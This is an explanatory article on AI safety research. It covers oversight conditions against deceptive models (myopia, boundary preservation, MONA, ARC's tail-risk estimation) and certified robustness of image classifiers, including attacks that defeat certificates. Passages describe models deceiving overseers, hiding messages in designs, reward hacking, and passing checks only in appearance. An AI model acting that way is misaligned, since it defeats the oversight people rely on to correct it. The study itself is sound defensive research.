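Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measured how close a model was to deception. Every model above 80 would be deceptive, and one training step could raise the score by at most 5. If the overseer checks the model every four steps, the score can rise by 20 between checks, so the condition has to exclude every model above 60. Models between 60 and 80 therefore fail even though they are safe. Checking after every step would allow a limit of 75 but require four times as much oversight.

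These false alarms may or may not matter, depending on which models they exclude. If the most capable safe models score between 60 and 80, developers will be tempted to drop the condition. Hubinger notes that the condition also can't be too specific. If it prescribed exactly how a model must work, developers could never train a model more competent than one they could specify themselves, which would defeat the purpose of machine learning.

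### Myopia as a candidate

Hubinger's leading candidate for the condition was myopia. A myopic model optimizes only its immediate output and does not sacrifice it for later gains. Deception appears to require such a sacrifice, because a deceptive model sets aside its own goals now, behaving as its trainers want, so that it can achieve them later. A myopic model would therefore have to stop being myopic before it could become deceptive, and developers could step in at that point.

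*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), which Hubinger co-wrote, examines the simplest version of myopia, called "time-limited", in which the agent gives no weight to future reward. The standard example is an agent that imitates a human one step at a time and would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later. But the post describes several ways in which an agent that meets this condition could still be deceptive.

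A less strict form of myopia lets the model look ahead for a limited time. According to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), nobody knows how to choose a limit that is long enough for the model to be competitive but short enough to rule out deception. Even with a well-chosen limit, a model can have reasons to care about the future, for example when it cannot tell which of several situations it is in.

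*LCDT* proposes another kind of myopia. An agent that follows this decision theory acts as if its actions could not influence other agents' decisions or its own later ones. It therefore sees no benefit in misleading an overseer. One commenter objected that this covers only the part of the agent that makes decisions. A capable agent must also learn about the world, and nobody has shown that the parts that learn are myopic too.

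A more basic difficulty is that a model imitating far-sighted people must reason about distant consequences to predict what they would do. Critics asked in what sense such a model is still myopic. Defenders replied that it is myopic in the sense of being non-deceptive, which they said is the only sense that matters. Under that definition, myopia guarantees non-deception, but it is also just as hard to check, so there is no reason to use it as a separate condition.

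Nobody can yet check whether a model is myopic. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which rewards a model only for its immediate output, from myopic cognition, which concerns how the model reasons. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it. According to the post, it is also unclear exactly what myopic cognition is, so an overseer doesn't know precisely what to look for in the network.

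One reader suggested checking instead that a model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its goals, because a deceptive model defects later, after gaining power. The reader expected this condition to reduce capability less than myopia would.

### Conditions on what happens in the world

Myopia is a condition on how a model reasons. In December 2022, the researcher David Dalrymple instead proposed conditions on events in the world, as part of a plan called the Open Agency Architecture. He argued that people can rule out catastrophe without specifying everything they value. In the same way, someone who understands nothing about music can protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

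His deontic sufficiency hypothesis assumes a formal model of the world in which one can examine possible courses of events. It claims that there is a set of features of these courses, each with a value of at most 0, such that:

- people can understand the features;
- if all of them are close to 0, humanity very probably survives;
- available technology can very probably bring them all to 0.

The required property must imply that the AI doesn't kill everyone, but it can be much weaker than full agreement with human values. Dalrymple finds it plausible that such a property lies in the large gap between these two standards.

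Dalrymple's main candidate condition is the preservation of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and everything outside it. He hopes to define these with Markov blankets, sets of variables that separate the inside of a system from its surroundings. Violence and pandemics cross the boundary of the body, so the condition would exclude them. Cancer arises inside the body, so an AI that only preserves boundaries would not prevent it. Dalrymple doesn't consider this an objection, because the condition is meant to provide safety, not everything people want.

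A critic replied that preserving boundaries may be achievable but is clearly not sufficient. People want some influences on their minds and not others, and both kinds cross the same boundary. The critic asked what specification would let an AI radically change someone's ideas without driving that person insane, and expected that finding one would be about as hard as specifying human values in general. Adding more conditions as a precaution could leave the AI unable to do anything useful.

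Dalrymple agreed that doing nothing is the most likely way for the plan to fail, but he thinks some valuable tasks avoid the problem. For example, robots could install solar panels without harming animals, and talk to people only from a highly structured script. He conceded that advanced general-purpose chatbots probably have to wait until researchers solve the full problem of aligning AI with human values. The critic objected even to the narrower version, because a malicious system could hide messages in the details of an engineering design or manipulate people by leaving information out. Dalrymple suggested penalising complicated designs, which might discourage hidden messages but wouldn't discourage omissions, since they add no complexity.

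The exchange narrows the hypothesis considerably. A short list of conditions may be enough for a narrow task with little human contact, but neither side offered a condition that clearly implies safety for a system that talks freely with people.

### Training on the condition

Hubinger wants to add the overseer's verdict to the training objective. A commenter on his 2019 post worried that this could lead to models that only appear to meet the condition. If ordinary training would have produced a misaligned model, adding the verdict might produce one whose misalignment is harder to detect.

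Hubinger agreed that this is one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model isn't trying to fool anyone, and at worst training exploits quirks of the overseer. He considers this an ordinary overfitting problem and thinks researchers can solve it.

The reply makes the problem easier but does not remove it. If overfitting produces a safe model that passes the check without meeting A, that violates basic oversight, on which the step-by-step guarantee depends. The next step from such a model could then lead to deception without any warning. Christiano had raised a similar concern in 2018, that repeatedly training away the failures people can see inside a model may leave only those they cannot understand. He advised that a developer unsure of its methods should treat one potentially catastrophic failure seen inside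 a model as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) objects to how researchers argue that A implies S. Earlier work had described plausible ways a trained model could end up with the wrong goals, and some researchers tried to rule these out by removing the assumptions behind them. The post argues that these were only illustrations, so ruling one out does not show that the problem won't arise another way. The argument for myopia has this weakness because it rules out one such case, in which a model gives up reward now for reward later.

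### Later work

Hubinger stopped work on the 2020 agenda before finishing it, and his views have since changed. Researchers have taken up parts of the idea separately.

Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025) tests a form of myopic training in which an agent learns to choose each step for its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent gains nothing from a multi-step plan whose payoff the overseer did not foresee. In the experiments, this prevented multi-step reward hacking (earning high reward in unintended ways) that ordinary reinforcement learning caused, even though the method cannot detect such hacking. This is evidence that myopic training can prevent one kind of bad behaviour, but it does not establish that the resulting agents reason myopically.

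Corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, is another candidate that Hubinger has mentioned. Work accepted for AAAI, an AI conference held in January 2026, gives it a formal definition, which myopia lacks. The work also provides guarantees over one or many steps and bounds the chance of failure when the agent learns or plans imperfectly. Developers would still need to find out whether a particular trained network meets the definition.

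The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has pursued relaxed adversarial training most directly. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically without finding an input on which it does. A deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for real use. This may be too rare for testers to see, but it should be far more common than a harmless model accidentally causing a catastrophe, so even a rough estimate could distinguish the two.

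ARC gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if a model's output is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a separate internal feature causes each extreme, and each feature is active on 1 in 100 inputs, the estimated probability of a report is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, assuming the features are independent. If they were always active together, the true probability would be 1 in 100, so the estimate's accuracy depends on understanding how the features are related. ARC did not know how to build a reliable catastrophe detector, and its methods had not yet outperformed existing ways of sampling rare events.

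In a more recent account of its plans, ARC reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than random sampling. The result holds on average over networks with random parameters. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure.

Like Hubinger, ARC concludes that checking the finished model is not enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's parameters were scrambled this way, inspecting them would reveal no more than testing the model. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record new structure as it forms.

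## How a certified robustness radius is computed

Adversarial examples are inputs altered so slightly that they can look unchanged to people, yet a classifier puts them in the wrong category. Brau and colleagues trace the discovery to two groups that published in 2013 and 2014. One was studying how attackers could evade classifiers, and the other noticed the effect in deep networks for images. Small random changes rarely cause such errors, but an attacker can easily find changes that do, by calculating which small change to each pixel most lowers the score of the right answer.

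The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, which here means training the model on altered images paired with the right answers. It gives no guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many published defences.

Certification replaces the target property, "no attacker can fool this classifier", with the condition "no change smaller than r alters the classifier's answer for this image". This condition limits only the size of the change, so the proof doesn't depend on how an attacker searches for one. Because the condition covers only one image, researchers describe a whole classifier by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

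The size of r depends on the distance measure. The Euclidean distance, written ℓ₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing each by one level gives a distance of 1.5. The other common measure, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any one value and suits attacks that alter every pixel a little.

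### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g, which returns the class that f predicts most often over noisy copies of an image. The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel value changes by an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Earlier researchers proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

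An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so f receives nearly the same mix of inputs and the vote cannot change much.

To turn this into a radius, suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f returns A on a noisy copy with probability p. In the worst case for a shift of length d, f returns A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift and B on the other, and the shift is toward the B side. Then only a copy's position along the direction of the shift matters, and this position is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

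Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Since f answers A with probability p, the original image lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary. The shift uses up d/σ of them, so the probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

A still wins the vote if this is above one half, which is the case when Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ is positive. The certified radius is therefore

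R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With more than two classes, let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the most likely class and the runner-up. The formula becomes

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

In practice most people use the simpler version, which is safe because p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A.

The proof assumes nothing about f. Cohen and colleagues also showed that a larger radius cannot be proved from the vote probabilities alone, because for any longer shift some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer. A real network usually does better than this worst case, so g may be stable well beyond R.

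Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new copies to count how often the network picks that class. From the count they calculate a lower bound that has at most a 0.1% probability of exceeding the true p. If the bound is above one half, they put it into the formula. Otherwise, the procedure abstains.

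Suppose σ is 0.5 and the winning class gets about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound is then 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Now suppose all 100,000 votes agree. The lower bound is the value of p at which a unanimous vote would have a 0.1% chance:

p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001

p = 0.001^(1/100000) ≈ 0.99993

Φ⁻¹ of this number is 3.81, so the radius is about 1.9. This is the largest radius that can be certified for any image with this noise and this number of copies, even if f gives the same answer for every possible image and the true radius is infinite. The reasoning is the same as in the rule of three, except that at 99.9% confidence, n trials without a failure show that the failure rate is at most 6.9/n instead of 3/n. Using a million copies would raise the maximum radius only to about 2.2.

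More noise also raises the cap, but it makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues got their best result at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25. The classifier was right on 67% of images without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 49% at that radius. For radius 3 they needed σ = 1, and the figures fell to 44% and 12%.

The theorem holds for any f, but a classifier that has never seen noisy images will give inconsistent votes and get small radii or none. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without training on noise. An alternative to training on noise is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, before the classifier labels it. The theorem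 still applies because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as f.

But the cleaner makes mistakes and can produce images unlike any that the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that led to especially harmful mistakes and trained the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 64% at radius 1, compared with 59% for training on the cleaner's output for ordinary random noise.

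Certification is slow because f has to run many times. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 50,000 images of the validation set would take more than 1,500 hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). *RRISE* proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares, with a one-time calibration to turn its predictions into radii. Lin and colleagues instead approximate the network near the image by a linear function and use it to estimate the vote shares. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices, but the lower bound then applies to the approximation, and whether it also holds for the real classifier depends on how close the two are.

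Smoothing also works for models that predict a number. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, average the model's predictions over the noise and certify that the average moves by at most a tolerance ε. If C is the variance of the predictions under noise, the simplest version of their radius is

R = σ × √ln(1 + ε²/C).

With σ = 0.5 and a tolerance of two standard deviations, ε²/C is 4 and the radius is about 0.63. Taking into account how steeply the average changes near the input gives larger radii.

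### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another approach is to limit how fast a network's outputs can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its margin, m, is the gap between the two highest scores.

To change the answer, an attacker has to close this gap. The shortest way is to lower the top score by m/2 and raise the runner-up by m/2. By Pythagoras's theorem, this moves the list of scores by √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. Since a change of size d to the image moves the scores by at most L × d, the answer is safe within the radius

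R = m / (L√2).

If the network's Lipschitz constant L is known, the certificate takes almost no extra computation, because classifying the image already produces the margin. But a useful value of L is hard to find. The usual estimate multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all the layers. If each of 50 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.2, the product is about 9,000, and a margin of 10 gives a radius of only 0.0008. The true constant may be far smaller, because one layer's most sensitive direction rarely lines up with the next layer's. In that case, the network is robust over a much larger radius than the computed one.

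Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can stretch distances, so that the product is 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing distances. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep the matrices within the limit during training. Developers can penalise deviations, which enforces the limit only approximately. They can also use a formula that turns any set of parameters into an allowed matrix, or change the training algorithm so that every update produces another allowed matrix.

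A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 still gets tiny certified radii if its margins are tiny. Training therefore has to reward large margins as well as correct answers.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The first, a standard ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but moving the image about 0.07 toward the decision boundary changes its answer. Its Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 100. The second network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The second network is more robust here despite its much smaller margin, because that margin cannot shrink quickly as the image changes. No attack within 0.24 can change its answer, whatever the direction. The 0.07 is only an upper limit on the first network's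 robustness, since an even smaller move in another direction might also change its answer.

Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The gap between two classes' values can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the formula of Cohen and colleagues. In practice, the vote probabilities have to be estimated from thousands of runs, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network gives its exact scores in one run.

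### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation calculates lower and upper bounds for each number inside a network. It usually uses the ℓ∞ norm, so each pixel value starts with an interval that extends ε in both directions. The method then calculates each layer's intervals from those of the previous layer. If the lower bound on the final margin is positive, no allowed change can alter the answer. Each calculation checks one value of ε, and repeating it with other values gives a radius.

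*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes each set of intervals by its centre and widths. A linear layer treats the centre like any other input and multiplies the widths by the absolute values of its weights. If a and b both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the interval for the output 2a − 3b has its centre at 2 − 3 = −1 and extends 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5 on either side. For a ReLU, applying the function to both ends of the interval gives the new interval.

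Each of these steps is correct, but the method forgets how the numbers are related. Suppose a network's margin is

f(x) = 0.5 + relu(x) − x,

and the attacker can choose any x from −1 to 1. The interval for relu(x) runs from 0 to 1, and the interval for −x runs from −1 to 1. Adding the lowest values gives 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, so the check fails.

In fact the classifier is safe, because the true minimum of the margin is 0.5. If x is at least 0, relu(x) equals x and the margin is exactly 0.5. If x is negative, relu(x) is 0 and the margin is 0.5 − x, which is more than 0.5. The intervals combine relu(x) = 0, which requires x to be at most 0, with −x = −1, which requires x to be 1, and no input satisfies both conditions.

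A tighter method keeps some of the relationships by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Since relu(x) is never less than x, the margin is at least 0.5 + x − x = 0.5, which proves the example safe in one step. In larger networks these bounds are also somewhat loose, because a straight line cannot exactly match a ReLU on both sides of its bend.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the remaining slack by dividing the problem into cases. In the example, the cases are the two states of the ReLU. When x is negative, the ReLU returns 0 and the margin is 0.5 − x, which is above 0.5. When x is at least 0, the ReLU returns x, which cancels out and leaves a margin of 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the classifier is safe.

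Splitting the range of x would also work, but more slowly. Intervals prove the left half safe at once, because relu(x) is 0 there. On the right half, from 0 to 1, they still give a lower bound of −0.5. Splitting that half in two raises the bound to 0 on both pieces, which is not enough. Splitting again gives four pieces of width 0.25, each with a lower bound of 0.25, which completes the proof. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so cutting every range in half just once would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split ReLUs instead.

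A verifier first computes a lower bound for the whole problem using little compute. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be negative or positive and bounds the two cases separately. It drops every case with a positive bound and keeps splitting the others. If it finds an input that changes the answer, it stops and correctly reports a failure. Once every ReLU in a case has a fixed state, the verifier can calculate the exact minimum for that case. The method is therefore sound and, given enough time, complete.

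The worst-case time is still exponential, but good bounds let a verifier drop many cases early, and modern verifiers process large numbers of cases in parallel on graphics processors. Developers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks.

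How long a proof takes depends heavily on the network's training. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), verifiers cannot certify networks from ordinary adversarial training in a reasonable time. Such a network may resist every known attack and still fail the check because the verifier runs out of time.

Developers can avoid many of these false alarms by including the bounds in training, so that the network becomes easier to verify. Loose interval bounds work better for this than tight ones. De Palma attributes this to the smoothness of interval bounds, since tighter bounds can jump when the parameters change slightly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) also cites evidence that interval bounds are fairly accurate for networks trained on them.

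Training only on intervals makes the network worse at classifying ordinary images. The best recent methods therefore combine two estimates of the network's worst-case loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The loss on an adversarial example is a lower bound, because a stronger attack might increase it, and the loss calculated from intervals is an upper bound. A weighted average of the two does not guarantee robustness, so developers verify the finished network, usually with branch and bound. Melis and colleagues, like De Palma, improve on this by having the network learn from a second, adversarially trained network. Melis and colleagues gained up to 5.4 percentage points of certified accuracy by matching the second network's outputs instead of its internal features.

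### Guarantee, cost and scale

| | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded networks | Interval bounds | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Holds except for a small chance of error, usually 0.1% | Always holds | Always holds | Always holds, and settles every case given enough time |
| Usual distance | ℓ₂ | ℓ₂ | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ |
| Cost per image | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network | One run | About two runs | From seconds to impractical |
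| Suitable networks | Almost any, if it can handle noise | Only those built from special layers | Mostly those trained for it | Mostly small ones trained for it |

The guarantees marked "always" assume exact arithmetic. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) judge in *Position* that interval methods and related methods with tighter bounds need too much time and memory for complex networks or large images. They describe Lipschitz methods as up to ten times faster than smoothing, but less flexible and often giving smaller radii. Lipschitz methods cannot certify standard transformers, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

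Lipschitz-bounded networks used to be small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Their training algorithm moves directly between orthogonal matrices. The network combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of the image sideways, an operation that leaves distances unchanged.

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for critical security uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The formula for a unanimous vote suggests a moderate increase. Reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius takes exactly twice as many samples, because 0.000001 is the square of 0.001. Cohen and colleagues also found that their certified accuracy depended little on the chosen error rate. The stronger objection is that the first 100,000 runs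 take too long to certify images in real time on most devices.

### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The table lists leading results for ℓ₂ distances. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The Lipschitz results come from Hu and colleagues and the smoothing results from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

| Images | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
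|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28, 55.8% at 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 69.6% at 0.25, 62.8% at 0.5, 46.6% at 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Lipschitz | 63.6% | 55.2% at 0.14, 39.2% at 0.28, 28.3% at 0.42 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Lipschitz | 45.5% | 35.0% at 0.14, 25.9% at 0.28, 18.0% at 0.42 |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, trained for small radii | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 |
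| ImageNet | Lipschitz, trained for large radii | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, less noise | 79% | 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, more noise | 68% | 40% at 2, 29% at 3 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing and the Lipschitz network perform about equally well at a radius of 0.25, and smoothing is better at larger radii. The comparison is rough because the Lipschitz network is large and its developers added computer-generated images to the training data. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a relatively small classifier to compare smoothing methods fairly. At 0.25, they did not beat a 2019 smoothing method, which reached 74.9%.

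On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead at radius 1, with 64% against 22.4%. Because certification is slow, Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, but the resulting margin of error of about 9 percentage points is much too small to explain the gap. The 64% is also well above the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported for the same radius in 2019. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered images.

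The ImageNet classifier that reaches 64% certified accuracy at radius 1 misclassifies 21% of images even without an attack. It classifies the remaining 15% correctly but cannot certify them at that radius. For some of these images, a change of that size may alter the answer. Others may be false alarms, where the answer is stable but the method could not prove it from 10,000 noisy copies. The number of false alarms cannot be determined from the certified accuracy alone.

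## What a certified radius does not tell

A certified radius guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a certain distance of a given one. People usually want to know whether anyone can fool the classifier. A correct certificate can give false assurance if the original answer was wrong, or if an attacker makes changes that the distance measures badly. A certificate can also be incorrect because of a bug in the program that issues it or rounding in the network's arithmetic.

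### Stable but wrong

Cullen and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and correctness with a classifier that ignores its input and returns one particular class with probability 0.75. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 then gives every image a certified radius of about 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.34. These certificates are all correct because the smoothed classifier always gives the same answer. But it would be right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes.

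In research, certified accuracy counts only images that the classifier gets right, so this classifier would score no more than 10%. But calculating that score requires the right answers, which a company using the classifier on new images doesn't have. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the right answers while the model is in use, and that no current method comes close to this.

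An attacker may also have altered the image before the classifier received it. Cullen and colleagues point out that the certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different answer, not to the nearest adversarial example, as researchers often describe it. If the attacker has already caused a wrong answer, that nearest image may be the unaltered one, and a large radius means that the wrong answer is stable.

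To turn a right answer into a wrong one with a certified radius of 0.5, an attacker must still change the image by at least 0.5. If the change were smaller, the original would lie within the certified radius around the altered image, so the classifier would have given both images the same answer.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an image can be changed, without making the change obvious, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer with a large certified radius. The attacks search for smooth changes that are large in Euclidean distance but leave the image looking natural. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a strong certificate. The less restricted of the two attacks succeeded on every tested image for which the classifier did not abstain. The table gives the average certified radii.

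| Images | Noise (σ) | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, attacked images had larger radii than natural ones at every noise level, so a rule that rejects images with small radii would have rejected the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the same rule would have helped at the two higher noise levels. But Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong categories for each ImageNet image to save computing time, and a fuller search might have found larger radii.

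They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks that issue certificates based on interval bounds. One group of small networks, with certificates covering changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, correctly classified and certified about 28% of natural images, but misclassified and certified about 33% of the attacked images. All these certificates are true, because no change within the stated distance alters the network's answer.

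Cullen and colleagues argue that only a missing certificate gives users reliable information to act on. Users rarely know how large the attacker's changes are, and without that knowledge a certificate does not help them distinguish attacked images from clean ones. The claim goes too far if the attacker is known to make only small changes, because a certificate then proves that the attack did not affect the answer. A missing certificate can also be a false alarm.

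Certificates can even help attackers. A certified radius marks out a region that contains no successful attack, so an attacker who knows the radius can skip that region. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) presents an attack that does this. The attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks did, and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%. The paper therefore recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

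### Changes that the distance measures badly

An attacker wants to fool the classifier without being noticed, or sometimes just to keep the image recognisable to people. Neither goal requires a small Euclidean distance. Suppose a 224 by 224 pixel image is black on one side of a vertical edge and white on the other. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel changes one column from black to white. That column has 224 pixels with three colour values each, so the distance between the two images is √672, or about 26. The ImageNet certificates discussed above reach a radius of at most 3. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts for this reason.

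Changes in brightness can also produce large distances. Raising all of the picture's roughly 150,000 values by 5% of the full scale gives a distance of about 19, although many people would not notice the difference.

An image can also change in important ways within the same distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at a distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was hardly visible. No single radius suits both changes, because a classifier whose answer stays the same throughout a radius of 19 would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch, while one with a smaller radius might react to harmless noise.

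A better distance measure would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, anyone could classify images perfectly by choosing the class of the nearest example.

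Cullen and colleagues also list threats that don't involve altering an image at test time, such as backdoors and model theft. A certified radius does not address these threats.

### A radius that is too large

A certified radius can be too large, although a larger one is usually considered better. If the radius extends to images that show something different from the original, the classifier is provably wrong about those images. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. An attacker can exploit it by changing what the image shows while the classifier's answer stays the same.

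One published network for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, had a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the test images when each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.4. That limit is very large. With changes of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey square, so no classifier could have certified radii of 0.5 for images of two different digits and get both right.

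The researchers used an automatic method to make 100 test images look like other digits, changing each pixel value by up to 0.4. One of them also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of changed and unchanged digits. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatically changed images and 88% of those changed by hand.

On the automatically changed images, the certified network gave the original answer 96% of the time, as its certificates guaranteed, but it matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images it matched the human labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. The proof is correct, but the network is not 87% accurate under changes of this size, because the proof relies on the false assumption that such changes never alter the right answer.

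Making networks more robust made them agree with people less often when an automatic change altered the human label. An undefended network agreed 51% of the time, while two networks built to resist such changes agreed 8% and 16% of the time. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained to be robust at large distances still did worse than the undefended one.

Ordinary tests do not reveal excessive invariance because MNIST digits are all centred and straightened. The dataset contains few images that lie between a 3 and a 5, so a network loses no accuracy by treating the whole region around a 3 as a 3. The proven 87% applies to the same test images.

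Tramèr and colleagues say this problem is not yet apparent for natural photographs, because nobody can train networks that are robust enough. A radius of 3 on ImageNet is much smaller than the change of 19 that replaced the goldfinch, though hiding a small object takes a smaller change. For CIFAR-10, they cite evidence that changes of 25/255 per pixel value can reliably fool people, whereas certificates usually cover 2/255 or 8/255.

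### From the proof to the running program

Everything so far assumes that the certificates are true, but rounding and programming errors can make them false.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, studied networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used a complete verifier, which is supposed to settle every case. They then found pairs of images within the allowed distance of each other that the network, when run, classified differently, even though the verifier certified that the answer could not change.

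In the pairs Jia and Rinard found, the proof succeeded by such a small margin that rounding errors in the network reversed the result. They prove that if a continuous network is robust for some image of a class and does not assign every image to that class, then images exist whose worst-case margins are positive but as close to zero as one likes. Ordinary images rarely have margins this small, but an attacker who can choose the input can search for one that does.

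The errors also depended on the software and hardware. Jia and Rinard tested several ways of computing the same network on ordinary processors and graphics processors, and each had its own counterexamples. A certificate that holds on one machine may therefore fail on another.

Szász and colleagues explain that more precise verifiers would not solve this, because the deployed network would still round. Parallel hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so the same image can produce slightly different outputs on the same machine. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that is sound in such an environment. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as a possible solution.

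Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found ordinary programming errors as well. They examined a published certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks, which had three flaws:

- A small number added to avoid division by zero made the estimated Lipschitz constants too low for layers with small weights.
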